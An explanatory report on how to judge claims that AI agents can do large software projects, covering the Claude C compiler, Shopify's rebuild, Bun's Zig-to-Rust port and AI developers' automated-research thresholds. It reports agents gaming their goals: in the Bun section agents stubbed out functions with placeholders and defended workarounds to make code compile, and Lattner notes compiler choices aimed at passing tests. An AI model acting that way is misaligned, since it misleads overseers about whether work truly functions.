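# How to judge claims that AI agents can carry out large software engineering work

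## What large engineering campaigns are and what is claimed from them

In this report, a large software engineering campaign is a bounded project in which AI agents do most of the programming on a codebase of tens of thousands to millions of lines. The agents may port an existing program to another language, replace the framework underneath it, or build a new program from scratch. Such projects used to take teams of people months or years. In 2026 several companies reported finishing them in days or weeks, and readers have taken these reports as evidence of what AI can do in software generally. Judging that evidence requires knowing a little about how people keep software working and what the agents in these projects do.

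### How a large codebase is kept

A codebase is a program's source code together with its tests, build scripts and usually a record of every past change. Its maintainers are the people responsible for it over time. Companies employ their maintainers, while many maintainers of open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and copy, are volunteers. Maintainers decide which changes to accept and deal with anything that breaks, even years later.

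On most large projects, programmers change a copy of the code rather than the main version, then open a pull request, a proposal that shows line by line what they would add and remove. Somebody else reviews it, asks for corrections, and either turns it down or merges it into the main version. Review catches mistakes, and it means that at least two people have read each piece of code, which matters when one of them leaves.

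Maintainers test changes as well as reading them. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the software on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. For example, a test for a calendar might check that the day after 28 February 2028 is 29 February. Large projects have thousands of these tests. Under continuous integration (CI), a server automatically runs them on every proposed change and shows the reviewer whether they passed. Their main purpose is to catch regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it.

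Maintainers collect merged changes, try them out in preview versions, and then publish them to users in a numbered release. A rewritten program can therefore be in the main version, with every test passing, for some time before anyone depends on it.

Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and some requirements are hard to see. When the e-commerce company Shopify rebuilt its shopping app, Shop, existing users had to stay signed in and keep receiving notifications. The app also had to emit the analytics events that other systems relied on, such as the one behind its recommendations. A missing event changes nothing on the screen. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes this as normal in old codebases, where the code no longer fully describes how the system behaves because part of the description lies in people's memories and in what other teams expect. Local expertise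 is knowledge of a particular codebase, its history and its users that nobody has written into the code.

### Agents and harnesses

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work in steps. It reads files, edits code, runs the program, checks the result and tries again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions and feedback and keeps the model running. The operator is the person who sets up, steers and stops the agents.

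A harness can be very simple. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one built around a loop of a few lines, which starts a new session with the same written instructions whenever an agent's session ends. Each session begins with no memory of the last, so the agents keep progress notes in files for later sessions to use. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put most of his effort into the tests and feedback around the model. An agent works to pass the tests it is given, so if the tests are wrong, it will solve the wrong problem.

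Several agents can share one codebase much as human programmers do, each working on its own copy and merging the result, but the hard part is coordinating them. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first let agents of equal rank claim tasks through a shared file with a lock on it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. A looser scheme without locks was more robust, but the agents then made only small, safe changes and avoided difficult problems.

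Dividing the agents into roles worked. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, worker agents each finished one task and pushed the result, and a judge agent decided at the end of every cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents organized this way wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in close to a week. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) puts the number of agents in the thousands in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, the write-up of an interview about the same browser. Adding agents helps only to the extent that the work can be divided among them. If a hundred tests fail for a hundred different reasons, a hundred agents can each work on one, but a single dependency can block sixteen agents at once, according to teaching slides from UT Austin.

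### Why programmers distrusted rewrites, and why companies went back to them

For a quarter of a century, the standard advice was not to rewrite a large program from scratch. The usual reference is the programmer Joel Spolsky's essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000). It describes the browser company Netscape's decision to throw away its code after version 4.0 as "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". Almost three years later, version 6.0 was only reaching its first public beta, there had never been a version 5.0, and the company's market share had plummeted.

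Spolsky's main argument is that old code contains knowledge that a rewrite throws away. Programmers want to discard old code because it looks like a mess, which he attributes largely to code being harder to read than to write. He gives the example of a function that should simply display a window but has grown to two pages. The extra lines, he says, are bug fixes. One is for computers without Internet Explorer, another is for machines short of memory, and another is for users who remove the floppy disk halfway through. Each bug took weeks of real use to find, even if the fix was only a couple of characters. A team that starts again loses all these fixes, and it will repeat most of the old mistakes because it probably isn't the team that wrote the first version.

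Spolsky also argued that a company in the middle of a rewrite has nothing new to ship, which gives its competitors a lead of two or three years. Microsoft survived a failed rewrite of Word because it had never stopped working on the old version. He recommended reorganising the existing code a piece at a time and rewriting only the small part that is slow. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, thought this was mostly good advice and noted that Linux kernel developers tend to work that way, evolving old code into new.

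The essay rests on a handful of hand-picked failures, but its rule against rewrites has lasted. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) explains why he had just used agents to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust, but he still grants that "historically, rewrites are a terrible idea."

Agents bear most directly on the argument about time. Willison (2026) cites Spolsky's rule and writes that coding agents "change that equation". A 2026 migration guide by Anthropic says that moving a million lines of code used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years, and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Engineers used to risk their careers on such projects, since a team could maintain two versions for years and end up with a copy that had 90% of the original's functions. According to the guide, the worst outcome now is that "you delete the branch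 and try again". Anthropic sells these agents and gives no source for the older figure. But Shopify, which was deciding about its own products, reasoned similarly. When it adopted React Native, a framework that lets one codebase serve both iPhones and Android phones, it converted some of its biggest apps gradually because a rewrite would have taken years and stopped new features. In 2026 it chose to rebuild its apps from scratch.

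The argument about knowledge holds up better, though it is weakest against a port, because the agents have the old function in front of them and can carry over its odd extra lines without knowing what they are for. The old program can also serve as an oracle, which is a way to check automatically whether the new program's output is right. According to Anthropic's guide, migrations also suit agents because they can work on thousands of files in parallel, and each compiler error or failed test becomes the next task. Engineer's Codex (2026) is enthusiastic about the new rewrites in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, but concedes that the old system's hidden behaviour is exactly what agents miss. Spolsky's objection still applies to anything that neither the code nor the tests record.

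The campaigns of 2026 vary a good deal in size and in how much people did:

- At Shopify, a core group of six engineers working with agents took the Shop app from proof of concept to the app stores in 12 weeks, in the languages native to each kind of phone.
- Mike Krieger of Anthropic ported an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, running the whole migration repeatedly and discarding the output until the third run.
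- GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agents to the language Rust, as Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, recounts, and Jaloza (2026), in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, describes a similar move at Microsoft on a system that stayed live throughout.
- Andreas Kling ported parts of the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a new web browser, in work that he described as "human-directed, not autonomous code generation", in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*.

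Shopify's engineers found that asking a model to turn the old app into the new one in a single pass produced a large amount of code that nobody could maintain or ship. They built a system that divides each screen into small checkpoints. Each checkpoint has to pass tests, a visual comparison with the running app and review by two AI reviewers told to look for faults, and then a person has to approve it. Generated code could still meet the requirements but introduce duplication or performance problems, and Shopify concluded that expertise in the two phone platforms "remained essential".

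### Four claims from one success

Such details tend to drop out as a story travels. The headlines about GitHub's port credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, according to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, whereas InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) also mentions 128 pull requests and human review. With the people out of the picture, one finished project can seem to support any of four claims:

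1. Agents did this once.
2. Agents can usually do it.
3. Having agents do it saves work for the people who maintain the software.
4. Agents can replace those people.

The first, an existence claim, is that a system has done something at least once under stated conditions. The second is about reliability, the share of attempts that succeed over a stated range of tasks and conditions. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, as an invented example shows.

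Suppose a ferry company takes bookings with a 200,000-line program written in an ageing language. In one week, AI agents port it to a newer language, and the new program passes all 4,000 tests. To confirm this, an outsider needs the new program, the tests, and a log showing that the agents wrote the code and what help they had.

The ferry company's program is only one data point for the second claim. To test that claim, someone would have to choose, say, twenty comparable booking programs before knowing how any of them would turn out, run the same agents on each, and count the failures along with the successes. If nine of the twenty ports worked, the second claim would be false, though the first would still be true.

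Now suppose nineteen work. Ines and Paul may still be worse off, because they might spend ten weeks reading unfamiliar code and hunting for fares that are a cent wrong, then fix bugs more slowly afterwards because they no longer know the code well. Testing the third claim requires a record of their hours over many months and a fair estimate of the hours the old program would have taken. The success rate doesn't settle the claim either way, since even agents that fail half the time can save a great deal of work if their failures are quick to spot and easy to discard.

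Suppose, finally, that the hours do fall by half and the company lets both maintainers go. In March the harbour authority changes its tariffs. In June a travel agency complains that its group discount has vanished. The discount turns out to have been a rounding error in the old program, and the agency had relied on it for eleven years. Someone has to decide whether to put the error back. Evidence for the fourth claim would be a long run of such episodes handled at least as well as before, without Ines, Paul or anyone they had taught. The port can't be that evidence, however good it was, because Ines and Paul were both there throughout.

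### Who relies on these claims

Companies need the second and third claims when they decide which tools to buy and whether to start a migration they have put off for years. Much of what is available for them to read comes from sellers. Anthropic ends its guide by inviting readers to pick the codebase they have been tolerating and ask Claude what a migration would look like. GitHub sells Copilot, and Cursor sells its editor. Some of these accounts describe openly what went wrong, as Lin's does with the locks, but a seller has little reason to publish an account of a failed campaign.

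Maintainers have to check the code that these campaigns produce. One of Cursor's experiments replaced the framework in the company's own product over three weeks, with about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result was passing CI, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. At Shopify, the teams responsible for individual features joined midway through the Shop migration to validate their own areas and cover the unusual cases.

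AI developers and governments use the same campaigns to judge how capable models have become. Carlini designed his compiler project as a "capability benchmark" and has given it to successive Claude models to see what they can barely do now and prepare for what they will later do reliably. For some purposes, a single success is enough. A capability threshold, for example, is a level of ability that counts as reached once a system has shown it can do a given thing. A government worried about attacks on software has reason to set one, because an attacker can try many times and needs only one attempt to work. A labour ministry estimating how many programmers will need other jobs would need evidence for the fourth claim, and the compiler provides almost none.

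## Stating the claim: done once, done reliably, or done in place of people

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its two new models had "helped our engineers complete otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Nobody could show this claim to be false, because it leaves out how large the migrations were, what the engineers did themselves, what "complete" meant, and how many other migrations went wrong. A claim like this needs to include those details before anyone can test it.

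### Writing a claim that someone can check

Six questions cover most of what is missing. The table puts them to Anthropic's sentence and then answers them for an invented project.

| Question | Anthropic's sentence | An invented claim that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Task: what did the agents have to produce? | "Software migrations" | A port of a 300,000-line payroll program from Java to Go, with the same behaviour |
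| Starting materials: what did they work from? | Not stated | All the source code, 9,000 tests and a running copy of the old program |
| Model and harness: which agents, set up how? | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; harness not stated | Fable 5.2, at most 40 agents at once, no internet access, $60,000 of tokens |
| Human involvement: who helped, and how much? | Engineers took part | Two engineers who knew the old program spent 150 hours on instructions, questions and repairs |
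| Standard of success: what counted as done? | "Complete" | Every test passes, and both programs compute the same pay, to the cent, for the past 24 months |
| Range of cases: how many attempts, chosen how? | More than one success | One of five similar programs that the company picked in advance; the agents met the standard on three |

The longer claim is less impressive, and it could turn out to be wrong. A sceptic could ask what happened to the other two programs, or rerun the pay comparison on a month that the company had left out. The details in the claim also limit what a reader may conclude. The agents would have had a harder job without a running copy of the old program, so this result is weak evidence about companies that no longer have one. The 150 hours might also have been far too few if the two engineers had never seen the program before.

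The table has no row for "otherwise-infeasible" because that claim is about what would have happened without the models. It needs separate evidence, however well the port went.

Starting materials are easy to overlook, especially when a claim includes the words "from scratch". The headline of TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes Fable 5.2 building an operating system from scratch. That could mean the agents began with an empty folder, that they also had no internet access, or that they had nothing to compare their work with. It almost certainly can't mean the model knew nothing about existing operating systems, since their source code has been public for decades and AI companies train models on public code.

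### What one run can prove

One genuine success is enough to prove an existence claim. If agents ported one payroll program under the stated conditions, they can do it under those conditions, even if later attempts fail.

A failure proves much less. Anyone who gave up on Cursor's agents while they were still sharing a locked file would have blamed the agents for a fault in the harness. To argue that a model can't do something, an evaluator has to try different harnesses, instructions and budgets, and even then can conclude only that nobody has found a way yet.

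A single success shows only that the success rate is above zero, and a single failure shows only that it is below 100%. With enough attempts, an agent that succeeds 2% of the time can produce a finished port to announce, just as one that succeeds 98% of the time can. In fifty independent attempts, the 2% agent has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A claim should therefore include the number of attempts. Mike Krieger kept the third run of his port, and someone who heard only about that run would think the job was easier than it was.

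A capability threshold turns an existence claim into a trigger for action. Someone decides in advance that an ability matters, defines what would count as having it, and says what will happen once a system has it. The threshold concerns what the system can do at its best, so evaluators should work hard to bring the ability out and count their best run. A reliability claim concerns ordinary performance, so evaluators should count every run and use the harness and helpers that a real user would have.

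A model can meet a capability threshold by completing a task once, even if it fails nine times out of ten, so it may still be a poor choice for routine work. But a threshold can also require reliability, such as success on 80% of a set of tasks, and then a single success is not enough.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini's C compiler, from February 2026, is a good project to try this on because he described the conditions of the work in unusual detail and released the code. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is written in C, and programmers usually compile it with GCC, a free compiler that dates from the 1980s.

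Carlini asked for a new compiler written in Rust, without code from any other project. It had to be compatible with GCC, compile the Linux kernel and produce code for several kinds of processor. He specified a few points of the design and left the rest to the agents. Sixteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked for two weeks over nearly 2,000 sessions. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000.

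The result was a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux 6.9 for x86 processors (used in most desktop computers), ARM processors (used in most phones) and the newer RISC-V processors. It also compiles the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, passes 99% of most compiler test suites, and can compile and run the game Doom.

No person supervised the agents step by step, but Carlini did a lot for them through the harness. When new features began to break old ones near the end, he set up continuous integration with stricter checks on what the agents could add. The agents also had trouble with the Linux kernel because compiling it is effectively one enormous test. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

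Carlini used GCC as an oracle. His new harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. This let each agent work on a different bug in a different file. The agents had been failing at a job that the same model could do with a better harness. But a person had to notice the problem and think of the solution, so this episode counts as human involvement, and the working copy of GCC counts as a starting material.

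Earlier Claude models had done worse on the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project. With Opus 4.6, Carlini was again looking for the limit of what a model could "just barely achieve". Success rates are likely to be low at that limit, so the compiler is a poor guide to how well or badly the same model would do on ordinary work.

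He also lists what the compiler couldn't do:

- An x86 computer can start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start that way. The agents' version came to more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. The compiler calls GCC for this part, which Carlini describes as cheating. On ARM and RISC-V it does all the compiling itself.
- The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces into one program, were unfinished and still had bugs. Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration video.
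- The programs it produces are slow. With every optimization switched on, they are less efficient than GCC's are with every optimization off.
- It builds many projects but not all of them, and Carlini says that it can't yet take the place of a real compiler.

He tried hard to fix several of these problems and only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes "frequently broke existing functionality".

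### An expert reads the code

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, is unusually well qualified to judge the result. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the project a milestone for the industry. He wrote that the agents had laid down the basic architecture almost all at once, in the first major commit (a recorded change to the code), and had kept the parts working together as the program grew. He compared the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, before years of refinement.

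He mainly criticized several design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests, where a person would have looked for a more general solution. He concluded that the compiler wouldn't do well on programs much beyond its test suite, and he thought the project's list of reported bugs supported this. Passing 99% of the tests is therefore weaker evidence that the compiler will work on other programs than it would be for a compiler that people had written without aiming so closely at those tests.

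Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation, meaning that the agents had no internet access while they worked. But Lattner says Claude had learned from the code of both LLVM and GCC in training, and had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. Some observers also found files that closely resembled existing ones. Lattner doesn't hold this against the agents, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. Still, it affects how far the result generalizes to other software. Compilers have a standard structure, decades of published examples and an unusually clear test of success, and plenty of business software has none of these.

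Written out in full, the existence claim that this evidence supports is roughly as follows:

In early 2026, sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in Rust in two weeks, for just under $20,000 in model fees. They had no internet access, but they had existing test suites and could compare their results against GCC. The model had also learned from existing compilers in training. An Anthropic researcher built the agents' harness and reworked it when they got stuck. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families, but on x86 it relies on GCC for the 16-bit start-up code.

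Anyone can download the compiler and try it. The result would also meet a capability threshold defined as a model being able to write a compiler that builds a large real program, if the threshold allowed this much help.

Carlini reports one compiler from Opus 4.6 and doesn't say whether he abandoned any other attempts, so his result doesn't support a claim that the model reliably writes compilers. The 99% is the share of tests that the finished compiler handles correctly, not the share of agents' attempts that produce a good compiler. One compiler also isn't enough evidence for Lattner's claim that AI "can now reliably operate within established engineering practice", though the claim may well be true.

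The experiment also provides no evidence that agents could replace the people who maintain GCC or Clang. Nobody depended on the new compiler, so the agents never had to deal with users, and they had trouble adding features without breaking existing ones, which counts against them as maintainers. The findings are about Opus 4.6, which is now several releases old. METR (2026), from a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above even Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. A newer model might well get past every limit on Carlini's list, but someone would have to repeat the experiment with it and report the conditions to show that.

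### How much proof a decision needs

Whether one success is enough depends on what someone plans to do about it, and on what a mistake would cost them.

Suppose a firm would gain $400,000 from each successful port. If its engineers can spot and discard a bad port within a week, a failure costs perhaps $20,000, and using the agents pays off if they succeed more than about 5% of the time. If bad ports instead look fine, reach customers and cost $2 million each to fix, the agents have to succeed more than 83% of the time. The agents and the programs are the same in both cases, but in the first the firm could reasonably begin on the basis of one or two good results, while in the second it needs a success rate measured on programs like its own.

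For someone responsible for preventing a catastrophe, it makes sense to act on an agent's first success, and sometimes before it. An attacker needs only one attempt to work, so waiting for a precise success rate could mean waiting until after the attack.

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI won't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. In 2026, after testing a new model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release for that reason. OpenAI acted because it could no longer show that Astra lacked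 these capabilities, even though it hadn't shown that Astra had them, let alone how often it would succeed.

A cautious customer should ask for nearly the opposite. The customer should assume that the agents can't do the job until someone shows that they can, whereas the safety team should assume that the model may be dangerous until someone shows that it isn't. The same test result can therefore justify both holding back a model and not buying it. False alarms also do harm, because delaying a release costs money and keeps a useful tool from people who would have used it well, but that harm is usually easier to recover from than a missed danger.

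### The thresholds for automated AI research

Developers have also set thresholds for AI that does AI research, the area where a success in software engineering is most likely to be cited as evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the worry that such AI could speed up progress so much that many other dangers would develop very quickly. The thresholds from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe an ability a model might have and an effect on the pace of progress.

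| Developer | The ability | The effect on the pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of AI, and likely to accelerate further |
| OpenAI (Critical level) | An agent that is a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
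| Google DeepMind | Could fully automate the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost | Has sped up AI development, with progress substantially faster than in the past |

Anthropic's entries come from the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's come from the 2025 version of its framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

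A compiler, however good, meets none of these thresholds. The abilities in the middle column amount to doing research in place of people. A model that does a researcher's job once in fifty tries can't replace the researcher, so the thresholds include reliability and cost even though their purpose is safety. Caution has to come from how sure a developer must be that its model is still below the threshold.

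Google DeepMind plans to use early-warning evaluations, which are designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one of the company's capability levels. Its threshold for the pace of progress also requires that AI has actually sped up development, so demonstrating what a model could do is not enough.

OpenAI relies on tests and expert judgement, and an internal group of its leaders recommends safeguards. Its lower level, High, is for a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI should not be the one to decide when a model has reached these levels. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement. The critique also objects that the framework gives no criterion for a superhuman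 research scientist. Models already beat people at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI would have to say what more it is looking for. The test based on the pace of progress is easier to check, but by the time progress has been five times as fast for several months, what the threshold should warn of has already happened.

Anthropic has published the most detail about its evidence, and outsiders have examined that evidence the most closely. In February 2026 it had to decide whether Opus 4.6, the model behind the C compiler, was near the threshold. The model had already reached the top of most of the tests it used for this. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, and argued that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

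METR (2026) found this inadequate. The questions were too coarse, and the sample was only sixteen people, so it mattered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, including its own tests. So the same model could write a compiler for $20,000 and still be well short of replacing Anthropic's researchers.

Later models made the tests even less useful. Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human results on every one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, according to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the company's evaluations. On one task, which asks for faster code, it achieved a 399-fold speed-up, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6. Anthropic nonetheless judged that it couldn't replace the company's researchers, especially the senior ones, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic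 (2026) argued more simply that Claude Sonnet 5 couldn't be over the threshold either, because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That argument holds only if the judgement about Mythos 5 was sound. By August, in a passage about an unreleased model quoted by Axios, Anthropic was writing that the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

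Anthropic defines a doubling in the pace of progress as one year that brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If a normal year improves the company's models as much as a ninefold increase in computing power would, a year at double pace would have to match an 81-fold increase. The baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to its research. In July 2026 the company reworded the threshold to specify that it has not been crossed if AI speeds up research a great deal but other factors cancel out the gain. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

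METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research and development. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Outsiders can't easily settle which figure is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

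Estimates of the speed-up fall on both sides of the line at 2, and people have read the same evidence differently. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

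In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she notes that Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it decided that the model did not meet the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision and thinks that such close calls come down to "vibes" once the company has gathered its data. On the threshold's other test, METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

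## Reconstructing what was done, by whom and from what starting point

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. By Sumner's account, one engineer closely monitoring Claude got the whole test suite to pass on every platform in 11 days. That engineer had created Bun, worked for the company that makes Claude, and was using a model it hadn't released yet, so the port doesn't show that any competent engineer could do the same with any program.

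Details like these come from reconstructing the project from its records. The best records are the ones the work itself produces, such as the commit log and test results, because nobody writes them to persuade anyone. The operator's remarks at the time are the next best, followed by the operator's later account and then other people's retellings, which are prone to mistakes. For example, Gergely Orosz's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* has a heading about 1,600 compiler errors above a quotation that says 16,000. Bun is a good project to practise on because all of these records are public.

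### What existed before the agents started

Bun runs JavaScript programs, installs packages and runs tests. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. In Zig, programmers manage memory themselves, so the code has to free each piece of memory exactly once, after its last use. Bun's code often failed to do this, and the team kept fixing the resulting crashes and leaks one at a time. Rust frees memory automatically, and its compiler catches many of these mistakes.

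Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and check Bun from the outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. If they had been in Zig, the agents would have had to port them too, and the same misunderstanding could have ended up in both the program and the test meant to catch it. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests and makes 1,386,826 assertions (individual checks that a result is right). The number of tests is a better guide to how much of Bun's behaviour the suite covers, because an assertion that runs a thousand times is counted a thousand times.

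Sumner had also done this kind of work before. Bun began in 2021, when he ported part of a tool called esbuild line by line from Go to Zig. That experience persuaded him to port everything at once this time, because a gradual port needs temporary code that someone has to remove later. Just before the agents started, he reorganized the Zig code to make it easier to divide into separate Rust packages. The 11 days don't include that work or the years spent on the tests.

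The agents also didn't port all of Bun. About 20% of its code is C++, and it contains several large third-party libraries, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser. heise's *AI Porting* wrongly reported that Bun was now entirely in Rust. It also described a million lines as rewritten, but the change added 1,009,272 lines, nearly twice the size of the Zig code the agents were translating.

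Once the starting point is included, the claim is that agents ported the Zig part of a program that had unusually thorough tests. That is still impressive, but it's weak evidence that agents could port a program with few tests, or one whose tests are written in the language its owners want to leave.

### From the porting guide to the merge

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in Bun's code, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a porting guide. The guide is about 600 lines long, according to Orosz. One rule bans several popular Rust libraries because Bun already has its own way of handling files and network connections. Another requires agents to leave a note wherever they had to rearrange code to make it compile, so that the changes wouldn't confuse anyone comparing the two versions later.

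Agents then built a table of lifetimes. A lifetime is the part of a program's run during which a piece of memory has to stay available. Rust programmers often have to state lifetimes that Zig programmers can leave implicit. Agents traced how the code used each field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for it, and two other agents reviewed each proposal. Sumner read over the guide and the table. The guide and table gave every later agent some of the local expertise that had been missing from the code.

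Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disrupt each other's work. One set aside unsaved changes, another restored some, and a third discarded changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the commands responsible, along with anything slow. Giving every agent its own copy of the repository would have filled the disk, so he set up four copies with 16 agents working in each.

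The commit log begins just after 7 a.m. Pacific time on 4 May. By 4 p.m. the agents had added about 760,000 lines, none of which worked yet.

Next, the code had to compile. Bun's Zig code was a single unit, and Sumner wanted about a hundred Rust packages so that it would compile faster. Some of the new packages had circular dependencies. Once agents had removed these, about 16,000 compiler errors appeared, which became the agents' list of jobs. Shortly after midnight on 6 May, 16 teams of four agents started on it. In each team, one agent fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes and one applied the corrections, so only a quarter of the 64 agents were writing fixes. According to Orosz, they ran until about 11:30 that morning, while Sumner and his colleagues slept part of the time.

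This stage also had a false start. Agents that were told to get the code to compile replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours the coding agents had stopped writing such workarounds.

The first program that compiled crashed when asked for its version number. After agents fixed that, they ran about 100 test files at a time and repaired whatever failed. Some of Bun's tests use up all the network connections a computer allows or start around 10,000 processes. The machine crashed several times, even after Sumner limited what the tests could use.

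The next stage was continuous integration, where the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. All tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and on Windows for the first time on 11 May. Sumner's published build records show at least two builds that passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor before the final build did, early on 14 May. The build just before the final one had failures on all six. "Every test passes" is therefore true of particular builds, and a long run of passing builds would have been stronger evidence.

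Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked himself that they were running. But the tests could still have been edited. In a Hacker News discussion, one commenter complained that the port had added a short pause to a test. Another replied that the pause suited the test, which was about reading a program's output after a few milliseconds. There can be good reasons to change a test. One existing test expected an error on data nested 25,000 levels deep, and it failed because the Rust version used less memory and could read the data. Readers can judge such cases if the report lists every changed test and the reason for the change.

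### Reviewers that saw only the change

At least two agents reviewed every piece of translated code before it was added to the rest. Each reviewer was a separate Claude session that saw the proposed change but none of the author's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong and find out how. There is a good argument for hiding the reasoning, because an author's explanation can make a bad change sound sensible. In the three-file trial, the reviewers also compared each new file with the original Zig, so they must have had access to more than the change itself.

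One bug they caught was in code that compiled and looked plausible. To close a pipe, a channel between two programs, the new Rust code handed it to a library that closes pipes a moment later. But Rust automatically freed the pipe's memory as soon as that part of the code finished, so the library would have used the freed memory and freed it a second time.

The example shows that the reviewers could find serious mistakes that the compiler had accepted. It doesn't show how many they missed, because Sumner chose to describe three mistakes they caught. The authors and reviewers were copies of the same model, so they may have tended to miss the same mistakes. Sumner later counted 19 regressions that had got past the reviewers and the tests.

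He says he compared a lot of the code with the original himself, but he can't have read all of it, since that would have meant more than 90,000 lines a day. Anyone repeating that two reviewers checked every line should therefore add that both were AI.

### What the operator did

Sumner's part in the port included:

- choosing a close translation over a redesign, so that people who knew the Zig code could understand the Rust
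- preparing the guide, checking the table of lifetimes and running the trial
- reading the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and having Claude change the process when something went wrong
- checking the tests, trying out the program and deciding to merge.

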